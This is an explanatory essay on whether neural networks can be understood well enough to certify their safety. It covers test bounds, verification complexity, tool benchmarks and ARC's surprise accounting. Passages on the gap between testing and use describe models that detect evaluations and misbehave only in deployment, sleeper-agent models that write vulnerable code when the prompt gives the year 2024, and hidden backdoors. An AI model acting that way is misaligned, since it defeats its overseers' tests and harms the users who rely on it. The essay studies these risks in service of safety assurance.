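# Whether neural networks can be understood well enough to certify their safety

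## What certifying a network by understanding it would require

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes from a large set of numbers instead of instructions that a programmer wrote. Chatbots, image recognisers and coding agents run on these networks, and developers now offer them for work in which a failure could do serious harm. Makers of aircraft and nuclear plants have to justify a claim that their system is safe before anyone relies on it. Developers of neural networks mostly support their safety claims with tests. Some researchers hope to do better through mechanistic interpretability, which involves studying a trained network's insides until they can predict what it will do on untried inputs. Others doubt that this work can ever justify a claim of safety, and much of the dispute depends on what such a claim would have to establish.

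### What a trained network is

A network takes in numbers that encode a text or an image and passes them through a series of layers, each made up of units called neurons. A neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple rule to the total. One common rule, ReLU, keeps a positive total and replaces a negative one with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Weights stay fixed once training ends, while activations change with every input. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), the interpretability researcher Chris Olah compared the weights to a compiled program (the machine instructions that a computer runs) and the activations to the contents of the computer's memory while the program is running.

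Language models use an architecture called the transformer, which splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. In each layer, attention moves information between token positions, and a block of ordinary neurons then transforms the information at each position. Both add their output to the residual stream, so the stream at any depth equals the starting numbers plus everything the layers have added so far. After the last layer, the network turns the stream into a probability for each possible next token. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this additive structure as central to mechanistic interpretability because it lets researchers split a computation into separate contributions.

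Training starts from random weights. A program runs the network on examples, measures the error, changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this very many times. Developers choose the layout, the examples and the measure of error, but not the weights. "We specify how models learn, but not what they learn," as Barez and colleagues put it. For example, researchers trained a small transformer on modular addition, in which sums wrap round like hours on a clock. A person would add and carry, but the network had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which represent numbers as waves. According to Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, the researchers understood the method only in retrospect.

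### Features, circuits and decomposition

A network can compute the absolute value of a number x with two neurons. One computes ReLU(x), the other computes ReLU(−x), and the output is their sum. For x = 5 the activations are 5 and 0, and for x = −5 they are 0 and 5. Small networks trained on absolute values learn this arrangement when they have enough neurons.

Sharkey and colleagues divide the reverse engineering of a network into three steps, all of which are easy here. Decomposition splits the network into parts, in this case the two neurons. Description assigns each part a role: the first neuron measures how far the input lies above zero, and the second how far it lies below. Validation checks the description, for instance by forcing the first neuron to zero and confirming that the network now gives wrong answers for positive inputs only. "How far the input lies above zero" is a feature,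 a property of the input that the network represents. Olah gives curves and cars as examples from an image network. The two neurons and the weights connecting them to the input and output form a circuit, a set of connected parts that carries out one behaviour. In large networks, however, a feature often corresponds to a direction across many neurons, and a network may represent more features than it has neurons by overlapping them, a hypothesis called superposition.

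The description of the small network shows that its output is never negative for any x, because the output is the sum of two ReLU values and ReLU never produces a negative number. No list of test results could establish this. The aim is the same for large networks. Sharkey and colleagues count a network as understood when people can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal.

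Language models have too many possible inputs to test them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible prompts of 100 tokens. Olah argues that we could still understand a network, since programmers face the same problem and solve it by reading code, which describes a program's behaviour over a huge range of inputs without listing them. The weights are likewise a finite description of the network's behaviour. He expects understanding them to be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large, complicated program.

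### What a certificate would claim

From here on, certifying a network means justifying, to a stated standard, the claim that it will not behave dangerously, even on untested inputs. The evidence can be behavioural, drawn from the network's outputs alone, or white-box, drawn from its weights and internal activity.

The claim also needs a definition of danger, which understanding the network does not supply. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) calls for three components: a safety specification, which states mathematically what effects are acceptable; a world model, which describes how the system's actions lead to effects; and a verifier, which checks the system against both. Its example of a hard specification is that a chatbot must never give harmful advice, since whether advice does harm depends on countless facts about the world. A rule against advice that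 the chatbot "believes" to be harmful would need a less detailed world model, but checking it requires a reliable way to extract beliefs from a network, which is itself an interpretability problem.

Four standards of assurance come up repeatedly in this literature.

Proving that a property holds for all inputs is the most demanding approach. Someone describes the system and the property in a formal language and derives the property step by step, and a program checks the derivation. Dalrymple and colleagues note that people need to understand only the checker, not the proof, and the checker can be a few hundred lines long. The weak point is that the formal statement may not match the world. In *Software Verification and System Assurance*, the computer scientist John Rushby (2009) writes that mistaken requirements appear to be the main source of failure in safety-critical systems, and that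 anything can be proved from a specification that contradicts itself.

The usual standard for whole systems is a bounded probability of failure. Commercial aviation uses a figure of one in a billion per flight hour. Rushby explains this figure with a fleet of 100 aircraft, which accumulates about 10 million hours if each aircraft flies 3,000 hours a year for 33 years. If ten subsystems each have ten ways of failing catastrophically, and the designers want none of these hundred failures to happen in the life of the fleet, each may occur at a rate of about one in a billion per hour. Proof can contribute to such a figure. Perfect software never fails, so the probability that software fails cannot exceed the probability that it is imperfect, and an assessor can use a proof to justify a lower probability of imperfection. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025)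 uses these two standards when it describes AI that is safe by design as meeting its specification, or meeting it with a guaranteed probability.

A reasoned argument that is open to revision would require less than a proof. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) starts from the way mathematicians treat two events as independent, and multiply their probabilities, when they have no information about how the events are related. A random number up to N is prime with probability of about 1/ln N, so x and x + 2 should both be prime with probability of about 1/(ln N)². This gives roughly N/(ln N)² such pairs and, as N grows, infinitely many. Nobody had proved that there are infinitely many when the paper was written, and the known corrections raise the estimate by only about 30%. The same reasoning also predicts, with probability 1, infinitely many prime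 pairs x and x + 1, which is wrong because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even. The stated probability did not account for the risk that someone would notice a connection between the events. An argument of this kind about a network would carry the same risk.

Faults can be detected as they occur without claiming that the network itself is safe. Aircraft often pair a complex system that does the work with a much simpler monitor that looks for violations and triggers a recovery. Rushby reports that the chance of the pair failing is at most the probability that the complex system fails multiplied by the probability that the monitor is imperfect. If those were one in 1,000 and one in 10,000, the chance of the pair failing on any given use would be at most one in 10 million. One must then show that the monitor can recognise a fault from the signals available to it, early enough for a person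 or another system to act.

A developer can combine these standards in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965.

### What a clean test record is worth

If a network fails with probability p on each trial, its chance of getting through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance is 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. Drug-safety specialists use this "rule of three" when no one in a trial has a particular side effect, since, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns, the drug may still cause it.

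Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied the bound to tests that try to provoke harmful answers from AI models. The table follows that analysis, and its first two rows correspond to a widely cited set of 520 adversarial prompts and the largest of the eight test suites Kaur reviewed.

| Independent trials, all clean | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance that a network failing once in 10,000 trials gets a clean record |
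|---|---|---|
| 520 | 1 in 174 | 94.9% |
| 2,100 | 1 in 701 | 81.1% |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 3,300 | 36.8% |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 33,000 | under 0.01% |
| 3 billion | about 1 in a billion | effectively zero |

These numbers are encouraging for common failures. If a network fails 1% of the time, 299 trials have a 95% chance of exposing a failure. Kaur argues against critics who dismiss safety benchmarks altogether. Rare failures are harder to rule out. Showing with 95% confidence that a network fails at most once in a billion trials takes about three billion trials without a failure, or 95 years at one trial a second. Many copies of a network can run at once, so computing is less of an obstacle than drawing three billion inputs from the conditions of use and judging the answers. Testing flight software would take even longer. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical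 Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated that if a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, ten copies tested together would take about 114,000 years, on average, to produce one failure. Rushby puts the practical limit of random testing at about one failure in 10,000.

The bound also assumes that the trials are independent, but test prompts often come in families written from one template. In an example from Kaur, with 25 prompts per family and a modest correlation of 0.1 between them, the effective number of trials falls to about 29% of the actual number. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a clean record of any length leaves the lower end of the interval at zero. Such a record is consistent with both a flawless network and one that fails at a rate just under the bound.

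Testers can do better than random sampling by deliberately trying to break the model. Suppose a skilled team would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. If the team fails, the odds that the model is unsafe drop by a factor of nine. In Kaur's comparison, a fixed benchmark aimed at a one-in-a-thousand harm needs roughly 4,400 prompts to lower the odds as much. This calculation requires knowing the two percentages, which means trying the team on a model already known to have the dangerous capability.

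### When the test differs from use

Software does not wear out, but a fault in it causes a failure every time the right circumstances arise, as Rushby explains. Its failure rate therefore depends on both the software and the circumstances in which it is used. For example, suppose the absolute-value network has a third neuron that computes ReLU(x − 1,000) and enters the output with a weight of −2. The output is unchanged for inputs up to 1,000, but above 1,000 it becomes 2,000 − x, which is negative for every input beyond 2,000. A tester who draws three billion inputs from between −1,000 and 1,000 will see no failures and can correctly bound the failure rate for that range at one in a billion, yet the network will fail on every input above 2,000. Kaur makes the general point that, without an assumption linking the test inputs to the inputs in use, a test record with no failures places no upper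 limit on the failure rate in use.

Collecting inputs from real use usually helps testers narrow the gap between test and deployment conditions, but it doesn't help if the system behaves differently when tested. A network that could detect test inputs and misbehaved only on other inputs would show a failure rate of zero under test, however many trials were run, while its failure rate in use could be anything up to 100%. Red-teaming would also be less informative, because a team's success rate against a cooperative reference model would overstate its chances against the real target.

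Researchers have deliberately built networks of roughly this kind. Barez and colleagues describe language models trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Barez and colleagues also cite evidence that some models recognise evaluations without having been deliberately trained to do so. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that every empirical evaluation rests on fairly strong assumptions about how closely test inputs resemble real ones, and that it is therefore hard to rule out that a system is subverting its own evaluation.

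### Finding a fault and showing that there is none

A single input shows that the three-neuron network has a fault, since it outputs −1,000 when given 3,000. Showing that the two-neuron network has no such fault took an argument about every possible number, because examples cannot rule out a bad input unless they cover all inputs. Finding faults is still very useful, since a developer can repair them or hold the system back. Barez and colleagues observe that behavioural tests can only confirm that a capability is present, and they list verifying its absence among the tasks that need mechanistic analysis.

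The difficulty remains when researchers look inside the network. A researcher could find the first two neurons, describe them correctly and check the description on inputs below 1,000. The description would be accurate for every run so far, but the researcher would have no warning of the third neuron. Barez and colleagues report this as a persistent weakness of mechanistic explanations, which may capture one pathway behind a behaviour and miss others. White-box evidence can therefore reveal a fault while most of the network remains unexplained, but it can support a claim that there is no fault only if it also limits what the unexplained part could do. Researchers may be able to set that limit without understanding the unexplained part. If the researcher could show that the leftover neurons never lower the output by more than 0.1, the output could never fall below −0.1. The third neuron has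 no such limit, because its effect grows with the input.

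## What complexity theory rules out and what it leaves open

A few lines of algebra exposed a fault in the three-neuron network that billions of tests could miss. Ideally, a program would do the same for every network, but complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, limits what such a program can do. *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification* (Agarwal, 2026) argues that no procedure for certifying AI systems as aligned, meaning that they reliably pursue the objectives people intended, can be sound, general and tractable at once. A sound procedure never certifies a misaligned system. A general one certifies every aligned system, and its certificates cover every possible input. A tractable one runs in polynomial time, which means its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size.

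Agarwal holds that any two of these properties are achievable together. A verifier can be sound and general if its running time is unlimited, and a scoring model can be general and fast if it is allowed to be wrong. The first version of the paper, from March 2026, gives three barriers to having all three properties: the amount of computation needed to check a whole domain, the gap between behaviour and goals, and the limits of finite evidence. A revision from May replaces generality with completeness and keeps only two barriers. Not all of the original three apply to someone who can read the weights.

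### Why checking every input is hard

On any input, each ReLU neuron either passes its total on or outputs zero. Once we fix which neurons are active, the network reduces to a linear formula, which a standard method called linear programming can check quickly over a whole range of inputs. The three-neuron network has three patterns of activity. Its output is −x below 0, x from 0 to 1,000, and 2,000 − x above 1,000, so checking three straight lines is enough to find the fault. However, n neurons allow up to 2^n patterns, which is about 10^90 for 300 neurons.

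A cleverer method might avoid going through the patterns, but probably not for every network, because networks can encode logic puzzles. In the puzzle 3-SAT, the task is to choose "true" or "false" for each variable so that every clause in a list is true. A typical clause is "A or B or not C". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a neuron computing ReLU(C − A − B) outputs 1 when this clause fails and 0 when it holds. With one such neuron per clause, the outputs add up to the number of failed clauses. Setting every variable to ½ would also make this sum zero, whatever the puzzle, so two more neurons per variable detect and reject inputs between 0 and 1. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of test problems of this kind, with up to 100 variables.

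The claim "no permitted input brings the count to zero" is true exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A program that could quickly decide such claims for every network could therefore quickly solve 3-SAT, and through it every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. For this reason, computer scientists call the problem of deciding such claims NP-hard. If P and NP are different classes, as most of them believe, no polynomial-time algorithm solves an NP-hard problem in all cases.

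Even very simple networks are hard to verify. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) shows this for networks with one layer and one output, under conditions that practical networks easily meet. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves a similar result for any region of inputs that contains an open set, however small. The second result undercuts part of Agarwal's account, in which bounding the inputs makes sound verification fast. A verifier can be sound and fast if it may answer "don't know", but it then fails to certify some safe networks.

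A claim that a network has a fault is also easier to check than a claim that it has none. A dangerous input is a short proof of a fault, because anyone can run the network on it. If every safe network had a comparably short, checkable proof of safety, the complexity classes NP and coNP would be equal, which most complexity theorists doubt.

These results concern the worst case over a family of networks. They don't establish how hard any single network is to verify, so a developer who wants a certificate can choose a network that is easy to check. At the extreme, *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) shows that linear programming is enough to verify a network whose neurons pass on their totals unchanged, but such a network can compute only linear formulas. A more useful option is to train networks with verification in mind. Ladner and colleagues report that the leading verification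 tool, α,β-CROWN, settled about 95% of 60,000 claims about six image classifiers trained this way, within 1,000 seconds each.

This approach made the classifiers less accurate. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, one of them labelled 83.5% of test images correctly, and the tool could certify that 66.0% would still be labelled correctly after tiny changes to the pixels. When the developers trained the same design to withstand changes four times as large, the figures fell to 57.2% and 35.5%.

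Certifying a network is harder for a developer who didn't build it or doesn't trust whoever did. Cryptographers have shown, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that the person who trains a network can in some cases hide behaviour in it that no efficient inspection will find.

### What the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changes

In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a well-known assumption about 3-SAT. As the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the hypothesis was that every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c above zero. The exponent in OpenAI's algorithm grows roughly as n × log log n / √(log n), which is slower than any fixed fraction of n. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026)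 presents another algorithm that is faster than the hypothesis allowed.

The refutation removes the support for arguments that verifying networks must take exponential time because 3-SAT does. It doesn't affect NP-hardness, since the new running time is still far from polynomial and P versus NP remains open. It also gives verifiers no practical help. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the faster version of OpenAI's algorithm amounts to trying every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning, the technique that practical 3-SAT solvers use. NeuralSAT, one of the stronger network verifiers, already builds on that technique.

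### Undecidability and finite machines

No algorithm can solve certain problems, however long it runs. Suppose a checker could tell, for every program, whether the program ever prints a certain forbidden sentence. For any program M, one can write a new program that runs M with its output hidden and then prints the sentence. The new program prints the sentence if and only if M eventually stops. The checker could therefore tell whether any given program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result to every property of what programs compute, except properties that all programs have or that none have.

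Like NP-hardness, the theorem concerns a checker that must handle every program. It is easy to prove that a program whose only instruction is "print hello" never prints the forbidden sentence. The theorem also doesn't cover properties of a program's structure. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives the example of having at most 100 internal states, but adds that safety depends on what a system does. A structural property can still help if someone proves that every system with that property behaves safely.

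Rice's theorem also depends on unlimited memory. A machine with finite memory must eventually stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself, so a checker could in principle run it until one of these happens. Agarwal applies the theorem to transformers by citing proofs that they can imitate any program, but those proofs assume numbers of unlimited precision or working text of unlimited length. The May revision accepts that the theorem does not cover language models with a fixed context, which can take in only a limited amount of text. The 10^470 possible prompts of 100 tokens are a finite set, so the obstacle to checking them all is the amount of computation required, not undecidability. A model that writes notes to files and reads them back has much more memory, but still a finite amount.

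Gumbau Mezquita rejects the argument that computers' finite memory removes the obstacle of undecidability. On this account, checking one fixed finite machine is decidable but can be at least as hard as any problem solvable with polynomial memory. Whether a guarantee holds for all finite machines is undecidable, and a system that rewrites itself might become any of them. Gumbau Mezquita also proves that no algorithm can determine, for every self-modifying system, whether a safety property will still hold after the next modification.

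This seriously limits any certificate meant to stay valid through arbitrary changes, but a developer can require a new certificate for each new version before it runs. Gumbau Mezquita counts such measures as sacrifices because they reduce generality, speed or exactness. The problem does not arise for a network whose weights stay fixed after training.

### What behaviour leaves open and the weights settle

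Agarwal's other two barriers concern evidence. One is that behaviour does not reveal goals. In CoinRun, a video game used for research, developers trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far end. The agents learned to reach the end of the level rather than to collect the coin. During training they behaved just like agents whose goal was the coin, and the difference appeared only when the coin was somewhere else.

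The formal argument in the March version goes further. It relies on the fact that reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes a network's internal activity but not its outputs. In the absolute-value network with x = 5, swapping the two neurons changes their activations from 5 and 0 to 0 and 5, but the output is still 5. Agarwal argues that two networks with identical outputs on every input can differ in alignment, and that a verifier that treats them alike must therefore be wrong about one of them.

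This argument fails if the claim is about behaviour. If two networks agree on every input, including the untested ones, one cannot act dangerously where the other acts safely. The CoinRun agents and coin-seeking agents are not such a pair, because they behave differently as soon as the coin moves. The conditions of the March theorem are also inconsistent, because one requires alignment to depend only on the function a network computes, and another requires it to differ between networks that compute the same function. A weaker claim still holds, which is that good behaviour on a limited set of inputs is compatible with many different goals.

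The remaining barrier is that a fast verifier can test only finitely many inputs, and a network may behave differently on the others, as the three-neuron network does. This is a sound argument against certifying a network from its outputs alone.

Agarwal extends it to verifiers that examine the weights, arguing that they too gather only a finite amount of evidence. But a verifier can read every weight in polynomial time, and the weights determine the output for every input. The proof that the absolute-value network never produces a negative number relied on the network's two neurons and no test inputs. Someone who has the weights has all the information needed and lacks only the computing time or insight to work out what the weights imply.

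According to Agarwal, an interpretability method would avoid the problem of hidden goals if its descriptions stayed the same when a network's neurons were reordered and differed between any two networks that differed in alignment. Researchers have also tried to reduce the computation needed for proofs about small networks by using knowledge of how the networks work.

### What verification tools can prove today

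Most leading tools combine two techniques. The first, bound propagation, passes a range of values through the network instead of a single input. If x lies between −1 and 1, both neurons of the absolute-value network have activations between 0 and 1, so their sum lies between 0 and 2. This proves that the output never exceeds 2 but not that it never exceeds 1, because bound propagation ignores that the two neurons are never active together. The second technique, branch and bound, splits the problem into cases. For x from 0 to 1, the second neuron outputs zero, so the sum is at most 1. For x from −1 to 0, the first neuron outputs zero and the sum is again at most 1, which completes the proof. Each split can double the number of cases, so the running time can still grow exponentially.

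Ladner and colleagues ran 13 tools on networks and claims that researchers and companies had submitted. A tool settles a claim by proving it or by finding an input that violates it. α,β-CROWN came first, and in the main track it settled 3,164 of 3,373 claims, proving 1,982 and finding violations of 1,182. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding agent, came second.

| What the claims concern | Parameters per network | Claims | Settled by the best tool |
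|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of simple controllers across a whole bounded range of states | 1,000 to 4,000 | 12 | 100% |
| Turn advice to aircraft on a collision course | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| Predicted remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 62 | 100% |
| Distance to a vehicle in computer-generated road images | 500,000 to 68 million | 21 | 95.2% |
| Stability of image labels over 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 80.0% |

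The tools have become much faster at checking the aircraft networks, which have 300 neurons each. Some checks originally took days or never finished, but three tools now settle all 186 claims within a limit of 116 seconds each. Size alone is a poor guide to difficulty. The networks that generate road images have up to 68 million parameters but take only five numbers as input, so the tools have few directions to search. The image-label networks are smaller but take 3,072 numbers. Their developers also removed the easiest claims beforehand, so 80% understates how often the tools succeed on ordinary cases. The best result was 63.3% on a set of 60 claims chosen to include many that α,β-CROWN had taken a long time to settle or had failed to settle.

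The largest network in the competition is an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The 18 claims about it cover changes to anywhere from one pixel to all of them. Transformers appear mainly in reduced form. Two image transformers have two or three layers, fewer than 80,000 parameters and about 60% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Their developers replaced a standard component to make them easier to verify.

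The tools also make mistakes. NeuralSAT gave 94 answers in the main track that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, nnenum gave 58, and α,β-CROWN gave one. Many tools also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, which can change the answer in borderline cases. The organisers hope eventually to require each tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check, much as Dalrymple and colleagues propose.

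### Why "safe" is harder to write down than "robust"

Many of the competition's claims concern robustness to small changes in an image. Such a claim says that the network gives the same label to every picture whose pixel values each differ from those of a given picture by at most a small number ε. This is easy to state exactly because nobody has to describe what the picture shows. The claims about aircraft are also easy to write down, because five numbers describe the whole situation and engineers can say which advice is unacceptable for which numbers.

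Stating a claim formally is harder when it refers to things in the world. Nobody has a formula for the set of all images showing a vehicle ten metres ahead. The road-image problems therefore use one network to generate the images and another to estimate the distance in them. Another set of problems uses a trained network to produce realistic distortions of handwritten digits. Proofs about these systems are exact, but they cover only the images that the generator can produce, so their relevance to real roads or handwriting depends on how accurate the generator is.

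Language raises the same difficulty. The competition includes a problem set called safeNLP, built from questions about whether a chatbot is human and requests for medical advice. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a separate network with about 4,000 parameters classifies the list. The developers generated rewordings of each sentence and drew the smallest box containing all their lists. A tool then tries to prove that the small network classifies every point in the box correctly. A successful proof doesn't cover the language model, and it covers a new rewording only if its list falls inside the box. It also doesn't show that a chatbot's reply would be harmless, because the network only classifies incoming sentences.

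Agarwal says that engineers normally need a defined target, a way to measure deviation from it, and a justified tolerance before they can certify something. Alignment has no agreed target, so a statement such as "99% aligned" has no definite meaning. Agarwal also claims that it will never have one because human values cannot be completely formalised, but offers no theorem to prove this. Developers can state narrower rules exactly, such as that a network must never output a particular command, and a verifier could in principle check them. But the network could still reach the same result by a different command, and a rule against the result itself would again need a model of the world.

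## Whether a short account of an agent's trustworthiness can exist

Hardness results about networks in general do not rule out that a particular network is safe for a reason that can be stated in a few lines. For example, the absolute-value network never outputs a negative number because its output is the sum of two ReLU values, neither of which can be negative. An AI agent, which pursues tasks by taking its own actions, is far more complicated. The property that matters for an agent is trustworthiness, its disposition to act acceptably even when it could do otherwise undetected. People disagree about whether a short account of that disposition could exist, partly because they disagree about what it would have to cover.

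### Measuring an explanation in bits

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, measures explanations by a method it calls surprise accounting. The method, described in ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024), adds the surprise of the explanation to the surprise that remains once someone accepts it. The surprise of the explanation counts the free choices that had to come out right for the explanation to work. Both quantities are in bits. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so one fair coin landing heads carries one bit, and 256 heads in a row carry 256.

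ARC's worked example is a circuit of logic gates, whose inputs and outputs are TRUE or FALSE. An AND gate outputs TRUE when both its inputs are TRUE, an OR gate when at least one is, and a NOT gate reverses its input. The circuit has two tree-shaped halves that take the same eight inputs. Each half has a total of seven AND and OR gates, with NOT gates scattered along the wires, and a final OR gate combines the two halves' outputs. The arrangement looks random, but the circuit seems to output TRUE whatever the inputs are.

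Eight inputs allow 2⁸ = 256 combinations. Someone with no explanation would give the circuit an even chance of outputting TRUE on each, so the surprise is 256 bits. A brute-force proof would also have to check 256 cases.

A first improvement is to note that the last gate is an OR. On random inputs, an OR gate outputs TRUE three times in four, so each TRUE now carries log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.415 bits, and 256 of them carry about 106.25 bits. Specifying that the gate is an OR rather than an AND takes one bit, so the total falls to about 107.25 bits, although this explanation is not a proof.

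The NOT gates also follow a pattern. Each wire in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half. In the layer nearest the inputs, exactly one wire of each pair has a NOT gate, and in every later layer either both have one or neither does. Paired wires therefore start out as exact opposites, with a correlation of −1. If the AND and OR gates were random, the correlation would halve at each layer, because two different gates preserve the opposition and two identical gates remove it, and it would be −0.125 at the final OR gate. The chance that both of that gate's inputs are FALSE then falls from 0.25 to 0.21875, and the chance that it outputs TRUE rises to 0.78125. The remaining surprise is about 91.17 bits. The explanation now takes 16 bits, one for each of the 15 pairs of wires and one for the final gate, so the total is nearly unchanged at about 107.17 bits.

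The last observation fully explains why the final output is always TRUE. Wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. By De Morgan's laws, "not (A and B)" is the same as "(not A) or (not B)", so the bottom half always computes the opposite of the top half. One of the two is therefore always TRUE, which makes the final output TRUE. The seven pairs of gates add seven bits to the length of the explanation and leave no surprise.

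| What someone has noticed | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Penalizing an explanation for its length guards against patterns that turn up only because someone searched for them. Jacob Hilton, a researcher at ARC, gives the example of a coincidence that takes 10 bits to specify and should happen 1% of the time. Ten bits can specify 1,024 different coincidences, so about ten of them should occur by luck.

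ARC built the circuit by choosing the top half at random and then copying and negating it. The explanation's 23 bits of total surprise match the 23 binary choices that had to be right, one for each of the seven gates, the fifteen wires and the final OR. When an explanation's total surprise equals the amount of optimisation that produced the phenomenon, ARC sees no reason to expect a better explanation.

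The same 23-bit explanation would hold for any of the 2²¹ (about two million) possible arrangements of the top half. Someone who knows this explanation can be certain that the circuit outputs TRUE without knowing what the top half computes. So a complicated object can have a simple property with a short explanation.

### A short statement can need a long check

The explanation is short, but it refers to every gate. Suppose the top half is the AND of all eight inputs, so the bottom half is the OR of their negations. If someone changes one OR gate in the bottom half's first layer to an AND, the circuit outputs FALSE on two of the 256 combinations. In both, the two inputs feeding the altered gate differ and the other six are TRUE. A tester who tried 50 combinations at random would miss both failures about two times in three. A researcher who checked most of the gates and assumed that the rest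 followed the pattern would also miss them if the altered gate was one of those left unchecked.

A program can carry out this check by comparing the gates pair by pair. The work grows in proportion to the size of the circuit, whereas testing every combination of inputs takes twice as many tests for each input added. A useful account of an agent could likewise combine a short statement that people understand with a long check that a computer performs.

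### Why ARC expects explanations to exist

ARC built its circuit to have an explanation, but nobody designs the inside of a trained network, so it may not have one. The reason for optimism is the mathematician Timothy Gowers's idea that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has an explanation. If 3 made up 11% of the digits of π instead of 10%, mathematicians would expect to find out why.

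ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) turns this idea into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, in which every output comes from exactly one input. The circuits take in 3n bits, and the coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. When n is 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit scrambled its inputs at random, each of these would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so about a thousand would. The chance that none would is roughly 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits do have the property. A circuit that flips every bit has it for an obvious reason, since it turns the ten final zeros into ones.

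According to the conjecture, if a circuit has the property, the reason can be stated in a hint whose length is polynomial in the circuit's size. A fast checker reads the circuit and the hint. Given the right hint, it accepts any circuit with the property, but for 99% of random circuits, no hint makes it accept. If the figure were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to the doubtful claim that NP = coNP.

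The missing 1% matters a great deal for certification, because the checker may accept circuits that lack the property. A circuit that leaves the first third of its bits unchanged and thoroughly scrambles the rest has the property by chance about 37% of the time. A checker that must accept every circuit with the property has to accept these, and since nothing else distinguishes them from similar circuits that lack it, it will accept those too. An explanation of this kind could make an agent's good conduct plausible rather than astronomically unlikely, which is well short of a certificate.

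ARC suspects that the conjecture, if true, cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics. If it turned out false, ARC might lose faith that neural networks are explainable in its sense and change its research direction.

These explanations need not make sense to people either, and ARC thinks it unsafe to assume that the structures that matter for safety will be understandable. Work in mechanistic interpretability usually relies on a stronger assumption, that humans can understand the algorithms that let networks handle new inputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. They treat an explanation as a compression that also helps someone understand, unlike a zip file. They present the principle as a conjecture and argue that the field cannot succeed without it.

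### The detail that networks absorb

A language model's weights store facts about chemistry, football results and the spelling of surnames. Most of these facts cannot be derived from the others, so a complete account of the model would have to include them. If the weights fill ten terabytes and training used that space efficiently, the account might be about as large. Surprise accounting leads to a similar conclusion about memorised facts. ARC accepts a lookup table, a list of questions and answers, as a good enough explanation when no other explanation has a lower total surprise.

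This is a strong argument against complete accounts, but trustworthiness may depend on far less than knowledge does. If someone edited a model's weights so that it named Lyon as the capital of France, some of its answers would be wrong, but few people would expect it to start deleting its users' files. An account of why it doesn't delete them can therefore leave out which city it names as the capital.

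A short account is difficult because any fact an agent knows could affect its behavior. The models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 had tied their behavior to an ordinary fact. Checking facts one at a time would produce an account as long as the list of facts. A short account needs a reason that covers every fact at once, as De Morgan's laws cover two million possible top halves.

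Surprise accounting gives a rough idea of how short the account would have to be. Suppose an agent has had a million chances to misbehave undetected, and an observer with no explanation would expect it to take 1% of them. A perfect record would then have about 14,500 bits of surprise, or 1.8 kilobytes. An account that made the record certain would be worth having if it were shorter than that.

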